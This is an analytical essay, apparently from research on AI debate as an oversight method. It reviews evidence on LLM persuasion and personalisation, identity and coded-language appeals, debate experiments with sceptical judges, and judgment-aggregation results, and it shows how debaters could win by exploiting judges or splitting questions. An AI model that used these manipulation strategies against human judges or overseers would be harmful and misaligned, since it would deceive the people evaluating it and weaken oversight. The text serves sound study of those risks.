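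The researchers also reduced every message to a one-sentence summary and compared the summaries. GPT-4's tailored and general messages presented the case differently, but their core arguments were largely the same. In the kidney debate, this would be like explaining the seven extra years differently to each judge but never arguing from A's age or rare tissue type instead. The experiments are therefore good evidence about tailoring the presentation, but weaker evidence about choosing different reasons for different people.

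The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gave its models more information about participants. It had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the simplest personalised version, the model saw the participant's initial position on a 0–100 scale and their written explanation of it. In another, the researchers trained the model on past conversations together with participants' explanations, demographics and politics. In a third, a reward model used all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

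Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing made it significantly less persuasive than that basic instruction did.

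As a rough estimate, if judges' opinions were spread evenly over the 100-point scale and each judge picked the closer side, moving every judge by 0.43 points would change about one verdict in 230, and moving them by 9.4 points would change about one in eleven. Tailoring would matter more if most judges were near the middle, which is likely on the close questions where debaters have the most to gain.

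The third method resembles debate training, since the reward model had learned from tens of thousands of conversations which replies changed people's minds, so its result is fairly strong evidence against a large gain from tailoring. But the study compared models that were given information about a person at the start with models that weren't, and both then talked with the person for seven turns on average. A model without that information can still learn a lot from someone's first few replies and adapt to it. The 0.43 points therefore measure the gain from having information about people in advance, which may differ from the gain from adapting to them.

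### The study that seemed to find a large gain

One well-known experiment appeared to show that personal data made a big difference to persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

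When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People who had the data did no better than people who didn't.

But the 81.2% figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with a human. Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article described that difference as significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). According to the correction, this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

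That interval is very wide. If a judge's verdict responded the same way as these ratings, a debater's 60% chance of winning would rise to 69% on the central estimate, but anything from 59% to 77% would be consistent with the data. The kidney model's 80% is slightly above that range.

Salvi and colleagues also compared the wording of the debates, measuring features such as emotional tone, analytical language and the use of pronouns. Personal data made no visible difference to these features. GPT-4 could still have chosen different arguments for different people, which these measures might miss.

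### Why the results differ, and what they leave out

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compare different things. Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues all compared tailored AI messages with untailored ones, and found a small gain or none. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compared AI with people. Their corrected estimate for tailoring is larger than the others, but so uncertain that the true effect could be almost zero.

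Studies still disagree about how much tailoring helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in its review of earlier work, notes that messages tailored to personality or values can outperform general ones, even though large studies of targeting find little added benefit. The information used may partly explain the difference. Age, education and party are poor guides to what somebody cares about, especially if most people on both sides share the same top value. Reinero and colleagues used the value itself and found a modest gain. But Hackenburg and colleagues' participants explained their opinions in their own words, and that didn't produce a large gain either.

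A debater trained on a judge's past verdicts could have better information than any of the persuaders in these studies, who had demographic facts but no comparable record of decisions. In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, a person's usual answer predicted their next one well, even on the most divisive pair.

Most of that benefit would come from choosing a side, but in all the persuasion studies the researchers chose the side for the model. That makes sense for studying political campaigns, which can't switch candidates to suit each voter. These studies therefore tested only the last three forms of tailoring, and the small effects they found don't show that debaters would gain little from choosing sides freely. Developers should probably expect tailoring to help debaters much more when debaters choose their positions than when positions are assigned.

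The studies also measured something slightly different from a verdict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, which measured persuasion by outcomes including changes in attitude, compliance with a request and how effective people thought a message was. A message can affect one of these without affecting the others. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charity appeals in which an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted and empathised with it, without consistently changing how much they gave. A debate judge who has to say which side argued better might reward the more likeable debater, even if neither has changed the judge's opinion about the kidney.

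### Does an opponent cancel it out?

In the kidney model, two debaters who tailored their arguments equally well cancelled out each other's gains. The persuasion experiments can't test this, because participants in the study by Argyle and colleagues and in both studies led by Hackenburg heard only one side, and only the participants answered the AI.

Salvi and colleagues measured the opinions of people who were themselves taking part in the debates. Someone who has just spent ten minutes defending school uniforms may be reluctant to admit that the other side was right. Participants tended to move towards the side they had been assigned to defend, except when they debated personalised GPT-4. A judge who only listens has no side to defend and might be easier to persuade, but would also hear a reply from an equally skilled debater. The effect on a judge could therefore be larger or smaller than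 the one Salvi and colleagues found.

An opponent's reply should work better against some forms of tailoring than others, and it helps least against the choice of side. In the sequential debates run by Carro and colleagues, the model that chose first took the position it wanted, and its opponent automatically got the other one. If the first debater has taken the side the judge favours, the second starts at a disadvantage however well it tailors its arguments. Letting both debaters choose freely could be worse. If both predict that the judge prefers patient B, they may both argue for B, and the judge will hear no argument for A.

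When the sides are fixed, an opponent can answer a tailored reason with one of its own. If the first debater tells a fairness-minded judge about A's youth, the second can tell the judge about B's six years on the waiting list. It can also point out that the "unfair" loss of 15 years is the argument about years of life in different words. It is unclear how much pointing this out would help, because the judge may still find the fairness version convincing.

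Omissions are harder to correct. If a debater leaves out a fact because it hurts the debater's case, the opponent will mention it. But if the debater for A leaves out A's ability to work, the opponent has little reason to bring it up, unless it thinks doing so will make the judge dislike A's side. The judge might never hear a fact that other judges would consider important.

The presence of an opponent could also change which techniques work best. The most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study packed the conversation with factual claims, and these were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In a debate, an opponent could check those claims and offer rival facts. If that made piling up facts less effective, debaters might try harder to match the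 judge's values, where they run less risk of being caught in an error. This is speculative, because no experiment has compared the two techniques with and without an opponent.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask people to choose between pairs of kidney patients and use those choices to estimate a profile of how much each person values waiting time. The same people would then judge debates about new pairs, with the sides assigned at random. In some debates neither debater would see the judge's profile, in some only one would, and in the rest both would. If a debater won more often when only it had the profile, but lost that advantage when its opponent had the profile too, the opponent would be cancelling the tailoring. If one side did better when both debaters had the profile than when neither did, that would suggest that it had better material for that judge.

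## Appeals to a judge's group identity

A debater can appeal to a judge's group identity by mentioning that the judge's political party, church or profession takes the debater's side. Unlike recasting a patient's case as a matter of fairness, this doesn't give the judge a reason that concerns the patients. If it wins the debate, the likely cause is identity-linked bias, a tendency to favour or reject a claim because of the group it is associated with, whatever its content. The group might make the claim, endorse it or stand to benefit from it.

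### Changing only the group

Suppose the debater for patient B argues that B has already waited six years and that waiting time should count heavily. It then adds one sentence. Half the judges read that most Democrats in Congress want waiting time to count heavily, and the other half read the same thing about Republicans. With made-up numbers, the debater's chances of winning might be:

| | Democrats named | Republicans named |
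|---|---|---|
| Democratic judges | 65% | 45% |
| Republican judges | 45% | 65% |

The argument about waiting is the same in both versions, so the differences within each row come from the name of the party. If the debater had replaced the six years of waiting with another reason, it would have been tailoring the content of the argument to the judge's values.

With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, each version wins 55% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall win rate would conclude that the party's name made no difference. But a debater could win 65% of its debates by choosing the version according to each judge's party. If all the judges were Democrats, the same tendency would be a systematic bias.

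### Party cues

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, tested something close to this on students with strong views about welfare. They read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare policy. One version of the policy was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus housing subsidies, job training and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month, none of those extras and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

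On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the policy an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group's ratings depended directly on whether the policy was generous or harsh. As in the made-up table, the opposite effects on the two groups nearly cancel out. If the groups are weighted equally, the average rating is about 4.1 with Democratic support and 4.3 with Republican support.

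The experiment didn't fully isolate the effect of the party's name, because the report also quoted politicians from both parties, and the quotations changed with the endorsement. In one version a Democrat said the policy would ease the burden on the poor, and in the other a Democrat dismissed it as "only a band-aid effort". The participants therefore read somewhat different arguments. The analysis also included only 72 participants, who were much more partisan than most people.

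When participants rated what had shaped their opinions, they gave the proposal's details 5.7 out of 7 for influence and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican only 3.3. In a later experiment, Cohen found that the endorsement worked by changing what people assumed the policy was like and which moral considerations they saw in it. Someone influenced this way could sincerely say they had judged the policy on its merits. A developer therefore can't rule out identity-linked bias by reading judges' explanations of their verdicts.

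Unexpectedly, the generous policy scored higher than the harsh one when Republicans supported them (4.9 versus 3.7), and Democratic support had a weaker tendency to help the harsh policy more. People may trust an endorsement more when it goes against a party's usual leanings. If so, a debater has a reason to look for surprising endorsements, although these may also be better evidence that a policy has merit.

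The later paper *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that estimates of the size of party cue effects vary substantially from study to study. It adds that a large effect would mean less for public opinion if most of it disappeared ten minutes after the survey. But an effect that lasts only a few minutes could still sway a judge who gives a verdict at the end of a debate.

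Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two Finnish welfare reforms as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms initiated by the parties they supported. Those voters could also have heard the parties' arguments for the reforms, so party loyalty alone may not explain the shift.

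*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This is fairly encouraging for debate, because a debate supplies information. It also suggests that telling judges to concentrate would achieve little by itself.

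Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, confirmed another encouraging result: persuasive messages work just as well on partisans when the leader of their own party takes the opposite view. The leader can still influence them, however. If the leader's opposition lowers support for a debater's position by 10 percentage points and a good argument raises it by 5, the argument is worth making, but support still ends up 5 points lower than with neither.

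Cohen expected group influence to be strongest when an issue is open to interpretation and the group has some connection to it. People already know what they think abortion is about, so a group's endorsement can do less to change how they interpret it. Few people have a settled view on how many years of life a year of waiting is worth, so the kidney debate is probably more vulnerable to group influence.

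### Protecting one's place in the group

Voters may use party cues as a shortcut. A voter who doesn't have time to study a welfare bill can reasonably trust a party that has shared their values in the past. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different mechanism called identity-protective cognition, in which people assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person could lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. If Kahan is right, people who are good at reasoning may be especially good at defending what their group already believes.

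Critics object that ordinary reasoning from prior beliefs can produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge who doubts that masks work suspects that a study supporting masks is flawed. The judge may be protecting their place in a group, or may just distrust a result that conflicts with everything else they believe. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to change which group endorses the claim while keeping the evidence and the judge's prior beliefs the same. Even then, a trusted group's endorsement might give the judge some information.

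The newer experiments don't settle this. Tappin and McKay's finding that effort alone didn't weaken party cues fits Kahan's account, since people can put effort into defending their group. The result that Brailey and Kelly reproduced is harder to reconcile with a strong version of his account, because people protecting their identity should especially resist arguments that their own leader rejects.

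A debater can exploit a judge's group identity without knowing why the appeal works, but a developer trying to prevent this needs to know. If judges use their group's position as a shortcut, better information should reduce their need for it. If they are protecting their standing in the group, better information may just give them more arguments for its position. Debate judges whose verdicts are private might feel less pressure to protect their standing than people discussing politics with friends.

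### Coded language

A debater can appeal to a group without naming it. Coded language has an ordinary meaning for most people but also signals to some listeners which group is involved. For example, "B has paid into the system for thirty years" describes B's work history, but some judges could take it as a hint that B belongs to their group and A does not.

Debate training could reward coded phrases without anybody intending it. A debater could learn to use a phrase more often after winning with it, without understanding what the phrase means to a particular group. This is one way debate could amplify a judge's bias, as Irving and Askell feared. Coded language might even work on judges who would reject an open appeal to prejudice.

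The hint would also be awkward for an opponent to answer. The sentence about B's work history may be true, in which case the opponent can't refute it. An opponent who objects to the hint has to convince the judge that an innocent-sounding phrase isn't innocent, and risks seeming to accuse the judge of prejudice.

Developers could test for coded language by replacing a suspicious phrase, such as "paid into the system", with a plain paraphrase, such as "B worked for thirty years", and comparing the verdicts of different groups of judges. The test is imperfect because the original phrase also suggests that B has earned something in return, which a judge might consider relevant on its merits.

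### When the group is a reason

A judge's group membership can change how they respond to an argument without making them biased. Suppose a judge has spent four years on dialysis, the treatment that does the work of failed kidneys, and the debater for B describes what six years of it are like. The description may move this judge more than it moves other judges, but the judge is drawing on experience and would probably find it just as convincing if it came from a doctor. Siding with B merely on hearing that other dialysis patients did would look more like identity-linked bias.

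Dialysis patients know more than most people about what waiting involves, so their endorsement is some evidence about how much waiting should matter. A test that only changed the name of the group would wrongly count the judge's trust in the patients' knowledge as bias. A further check is to give the judge a full account of life on dialysis. If the endorsement then stops mattering to the judge, it was probably a substitute for that information. If it matters as much as before, bias becomes a more likely explanation.

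When a judge's values come from a religious identity, appeals to those values need to be distinguished from appeals to the identity itself. Suppose a judge believes, as a matter of faith, that eight years of one person's life are worth no less than fifteen years of another's. A debater that argues for B from this principle is tailoring its argument to the judge's values. The judge may hold the principle because of a religious upbringing, but the argument would still work if an atheist made it. A debater that says only "your church supports B" is relying on the judge's membership in the group.

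The definition fits less well when the judge thinks the church has authority on moral questions. That judge considers the church's teaching a reason in itself and would say so. Cohen's participants, however, mostly denied that their party had influenced them. So it seems reasonable to ask whether judges would endorse the influence once they knew about it. A believer might, but a voter who learned that they had supported a harsh welfare policy because of its sponsors might not.

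Group loyalty can't be sharply separated from values, though. Cohen, drawing on earlier work by Kahan, observes that American conservatives tend to appeal to the sanctity of life when discussing abortion but to justice when discussing capital punishment. Liberals similarly see different values at stake in the two issues. People can sincerely hold all these values and still let their group's position decide which one they apply.

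### Judges with opposed beliefs

So far the evidence concerns people reading policies and political messages. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI debate could help judges who start from opposed beliefs. In the June 2025 version, they surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

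The judges assessed claims drawn from 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, then answered again after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in debate and one in consultancy, and judges could ask questions in both. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the 448 sessions of each kind.

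| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The paper emphasises this difference between the groups, but a statistical test of it was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

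A single consultant misled mainstream judges more often than sceptics. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Sceptics may be more suspicious of any confident adviser, which could explain the difference. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, where an opponent could challenge the false argument, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions.

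Judges' confidence also became more accurate after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is imperfect because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges' starting accuracy was only slightly higher, so this may not matter much, but less careful judges might gain less from debate.

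Debate was also less effective when judges were confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 62% of the mistakes they made with low confidence, but only 33% of those they made with at least 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Beliefs that matter to a person's identity are probably among those they hold most confidently.

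It is also unclear how much the judges' identities affected their answers. At the start of the debate sessions, sceptics were only about two points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general outlook may have had little effect on their answers about these particular claims. Or the two groups may have been wrong about different claims. The researchers sorted judges by belief, and no session varied which group supported a claim.

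### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human judges, including age, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the claims in character. These persona judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't know the profile and 78.5% when they did. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 70.7% of the time.

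Giving debaters a detailed profile of the judge didn't reduce accuracy, which seems reassuring. The prompt for consultants even told them to use the judge's persona to their advantage. But both sides in the debates had the profile, so any gains from exploiting it could have cancelled out. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how much one debater would have gained if it alone had known who was judging.

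The persona-based judges also did a poor job of imitating specific people. After debates, they agreed with the corresponding human 66.1% of the time, no more often than GPT-4o did without a persona. A judge that is right 78% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The personas made the AI judge more accurate, but there is little sign that they reproduced the biases a debater could exploit.

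In the June 2025 version, only AI judges assessed the climate claims, a separate set of 184. A consultant arguing for the right answer improved the judges' accuracy and one arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced it, while debate gave steadier results. This supports the idea that an opponent limits the damage from a misleading adviser, but it isn't evidence about people whose views on climate change are part of their identity.

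### When judges look for confirmation

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people can become more confident in a wrong answer while checking it. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

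On average, their research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but they were right only about 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Giving half the participants a list of AI-written questions to guide their research didn't improve their accuracy.

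This bias is towards an AI system's answer rather than a group's. But a judge who knows which side their party supports is in a similar position, because they also have an answer in mind before they weigh the evidence. If they treat the absence of a clear refutation as confirmation, a group cue at the start of a debate could affect how they read everything after it.

An opponent might help by supplying the contradicting evidence that the participants failed to find. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, but in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and a weaker model, they showed some participants a single AI-written argument for each answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time, more often than people who could only chat with the model (69%) but less often than the model alone (75%), which they were meant to be checking.

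### From correcting beliefs to judging values

The COVID-19 debates and the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, whose judges began with mistaken beliefs, are reasons for optimism. People with opposed outlooks heard the same kind of debate, and both groups became more accurate. But every claim had a factual answer, so the honest debater could point to studies that its opponent couldn't explain away. The most common technique, used in about two thirds of the debates, was presenting conflicting evidence.

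In a value dispute, an opponent can probably undo only part of a group cue's effect. Cohen found that endorsements changed both what people assumed about a policy and the moral significance they saw in it. Suppose a judge hears that their party supports giving more weight to waiting time. If the judge wrongly assumes that the rule would save more lives, the opponent can correct that with data. But if the judge comes to see the rule as a matter of loyalty to people who have waited patiently, the opponent has no false statement to correct.

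The debaters in the human experiment also had little opportunity to exploit identity. They knew nothing about the judge's background. The researchers told them to win but did not train them on the verdicts. They rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories. A debater trained over thousands of debates would learn from every judge who responded to a group cue. Even without such training, the models that Carro and colleagues tested tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them.

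An opponent also cannot always answer one group cue with another. If the judge's party has endorsed giving more weight to waiting time, only the debater for B can truthfully cite that endorsement. The debater for A can warn the judge not to be swayed by it, but Cohen's participants believed that party loyalty influenced other people, especially their political opponents, and not themselves. A judge who thinks the same way could agree with the warning and still vote with the party.

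## Choosing which values and sub-questions decide the dispute

A debater can also win by changing what the verdict depends on. It might raise a consideration that nobody had mentioned, or split the question into parts and have judges decide each one. Either move can change which side wins, even though the judges keep their values and answer sincerely.

### Arguments, values and audiences

Computer scientists often model a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. In the standard model, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) adds values to this model, because people in legal and moral disputes can accept each other's reasoning and still disagree. For example, one person may want higher taxes to promote equality and another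 may want lower taxes to promote enterprise, even though both agree that each policy would work and that both goals are good.

A value-based argumentation framework has four parts:

- a set of arguments
- a list of which arguments attack which
- the value that each argument promotes
- a set of audiences, where an audience is a ranking of the values.

An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value the target promotes above the value the attacker promotes, so an attack between arguments that promote the same value always succeeds. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) requires audiences to rank every value, but Bench-Capon also allows an audience to have no preference between two values, in which case attacks between arguments promoting those values succeed in both directions.

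Here are three arguments about the kidney.

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | B should get the kidney, because B has been on the list five years longer. | Equity | |
| Referral | Some doctors refer patients late, so the hospital should find out when each patient fell ill before it counts time on the list. | Equity | Queue |
| Delay | Finding out would take days, and the kidney would be useless by then. | Utility | Referral |

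For an audience that puts utility first, Delay defeats Referral. Nothing else attacks Queue, so this audience gives the kidney to B. If the audience puts equity first instead, Delay's attack fails, so Referral defeats Queue and the audience rejects the argument from waiting time.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as both audiences do with Delay. Queue and Referral are only subjectively acceptable, because some audiences accept them and others don't. An argument that no audience accepts is indefensible. "Objective" here means only that the argument is accepted under every ranking of the values, not that it is true.

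Now the debater for patient A adds that A would gain seven more years of life. This argument promotes utility and attacks Queue, so it defeats Queue for the audience that puts utility first. The other audience had already rejected Queue because of Referral. One new argument has made the case for B indefensible, though neither audience changed its ranking and they reject the case for different reasons.

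### Losing an argument that everyone accepted

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* offers rules of thumb for changing an argument's status by adding other arguments. The 2003 paper illustrates this with a legal example. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out.

1. Hal may take the insulin to save his life. (Life)
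2. Taking it violates Carla's property rights. (Property, attacks 1)
3. It doesn't violate them if Hal compensates her. (Property, attacks 2)
4. Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal doesn't have to pay. (Life, attacks 3)
5. Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life. (Life, attacks 1)

Compensation would also keep Carla safe, so argument 3 attacks argument 5 as well.

With only the first three arguments, every audience agrees that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. With argument 4 added, only an audience that ranks property above life still insists on payment. Adding argument 5 leads an audience that ranks life above property to conclude that Hal may not take the insulin at all, because it has rejected the duty to pay, which was the only answer to the danger to Carla. The audience that ranks property first still lets him take it.

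A debater who wants a judge of the first kind to condemn Hal can therefore begin by arguing, apparently on Hal's side, that he owes Carla nothing. The opponent's best reply, if one is available, is a fact, such as that Carla had plenty of insulin and so was never in danger. Bench-Capon holds that no audience may reject a fact because it prefers a value.

A ranking of values describes most judges only crudely. An audience that ranks equity first would let one extra day of waiting outweigh any number of years of life, whereas the two kidney judges trade waiting against life at a rate of v. Judges who make such trade-offs are still open to the same kind of strategy.

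### Bringing in a new dimension

The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by rearranging a choice without changing anyone's mind about the original issue. He called this heresthetic, from a Greek word for choosing. A common technique is to introduce a new dimension that divides the other side's supporters. *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)* (Shepsle, 2003) presents it as a strategy for people who are losing.

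Suppose 40 of 100 judges have a v of 1 and favour A by 16 points to 14, while the other 60 have a v of 2 and favour B by 20 to 17. The debater for A then mentions that A has two young children and B has none. If 25 of the 60 treat each dependent child as worth two years of life, they now favour A by 21 to 20. A wins with 65 judges, though no judge's v has changed.

The new dimension works because it divides B's supporters but not A's. If some of A's supporters thought it wrong to favour parents, the debater for A might lose as many judges as it gained. The 25 converts are also only one point from switching back, so the debater for B can try to win them back with another dimension, such as A's heavy drinking before the diagnosis.

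Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, describes how Abraham Lincoln outmanoeuvred Stephen Douglas in their debates when they competed for a Senate seat in 1858. Lincoln asked whether settlers could lawfully keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Answering yes would please Illinois voters, but the southern Democrats whose support Douglas would need to become president wanted him to say no. Douglas said yes and kept his Senate seat, but his party was split when he ran for president in 1860. He had given the same answer before, so the question may have mattered less than the story suggests.

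Riker thought losers would often have such an opening. *Leadership, manipulation and democracy* explains that the theory starts from the finding that majority preferences often fail to produce a stable winner. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker writes that often no option beats all the others.

This carries over to AI debate only in part. A cycle needs at least three options, and the hospital is choosing between two patients. If every judge already had every relevant consideration in mind, the majority would be fixed, and mentioning the children would change nothing. The strategy depends on judges overlooking whatever the debaters don't mention. Two debaters with unlimited space could mention everything, but with 150 words each they have to choose, and the judges will tend to decide on the considerations they hear in the speeches.

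### Splitting the question

Debate is supposed to handle large questions by decomposition, which means splitting them into smaller ones. Suppose everyone agrees that the hospital may pass over B only if two conditions hold:

- P: A would benefit enough to justify departing from the queue.
- Q: The hospital did not promise B a kidney by putting B on the list.

| | P | Q | May pass over B |
|---|---|---|---|
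| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if each of three judges is consistent, a majority can accept P and a majority can accept Q while only one judge accepts the conclusion, which requires both. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. It generalises a puzzle about courts, where a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A group that follows the majority on every question may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it may have to overrule the majority on at least one question.

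List and Pettit also prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No method always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts everyone equally and treats every proposition in the same way.

In a debate, the method for choosing judges can matter as much as what the judges think. These are the chances that the debater for A wins:

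| Who decides what | Chance for A's side |
|---|---|
| All three vote on the conclusion | 0% |
| One random judge decides the whole question | 33% |
| A fresh random judge decides each condition, and both must pass | 44% |
| The opponent picks one condition, and a fresh random judge decides it | 67% |
| All three vote on each condition | 100% |

The 44% figure is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. It applies to a protocol with a stochastic oracle, which draws a separate answer to each question. The 67% figure applies to debates that follow a single path, because the opponent has to choose one condition to dispute, and two judges in three accept whichever condition it picks.

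The parts of this split are easy to judge, unlike those of the obfuscated arguments that worry Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and every judge answers them sincerely. But Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the parts always produce the correct answer to the whole. If "correct" means what most judges think, splitting the question into P and Q fails this requirement, even though all three judges agree that the split is right.

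### What makes a split profitable

Let p be the share of judges who accept P, q the share who accept Q, and r the share who accept both. With a fresh judge for each condition, splitting the question changes the chance of a "yes" by

pq − r

In the example this is 4/9 − 3/9, a gain of 1/9 for A's side. The gain is positive when judges who accept one condition are less likely than others to accept the other. If the same two judges accepted both conditions, the whole question would pass 67% of the time and splitting it would reduce that to 44%. So the debater for A should look for conditions that different judges are likely to reject, such as one that worries judges who care about benefits and another that worries judges who care about promises. The debater for B would prefer conditions that the same judges are likely to reject.

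Adding conditions can make the result more extreme. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one although all three oppose the purchase. If ten judges each reject a different one of ten conditions, and a fresh judge rules on each condition, there is a 35% chance that they approve an act none of them thinks permissible. The chance would rise to 90% if the opponent could contest only one condition.

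Some pools of judges are safe from the dilemma, at least when they vote by majority. List and Pettit show that an odd number of judges will always reach consistent majority verdicts if you can line them up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. Judges who differ only in v meet this condition if both P and Q become easier to accept as v falls. They can fail it when they vote on a compromise. Suppose a rule counts a year of waiting as 1.5 years of life, and is acceptable only if that is neither too much nor too little. Judges with a v of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would agree by two to one that it isn't too much and by two to one that it isn't too little, but only the middle judge would accept the rule.

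A debater can also introduce conditions that weren't part of the dispute. In an example from *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016), two of the three members of a central bank's board believe that prices won't rise. The chair wants the opposite verdict, so he or she replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would raise prices. One of the two doubters expects no growth, and the other expects growth but doesn't think it would raise prices. Both propositions pass, and together they imply that prices will rise.

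Insisting that new questions settle exactly the same issues as the old ones does not stop the choice of questions from changing the outcome, as Dietrich (2006) shows in *Judgment aggregation*. In one example, a cabinet has three equal camps. One thinks the government can afford a deficit and should spend more on education, another accepts the deficit but not the spending, and the last rejects both. A majority therefore accepts the deficit, and a majority rejects the spending. If the question about spending is replaced with "Should spending rise if, and only if, we can afford a deficit?", the new pair of questions still settles the same two issues, whatever the answers. But the camps that accept both or reject both say yes to the new question. Because a majority also accepts the deficit, the cabinet has now committed itself to more spending.

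Dietrich proves that almost no voting rule is immune to this sort of rewording. Except on agendas whose propositions are only trivially related, an immune rule must let one person decide everything, give the same result however people vote, or sometimes give an incomplete or inconsistent result. A debate with a single judge already lets one person decide everything, though that sounds bad for a cabinet. If the judge is consistent, the discursive dilemma can't arise, but the verdict depends on who the judge is.

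### Contesting the split

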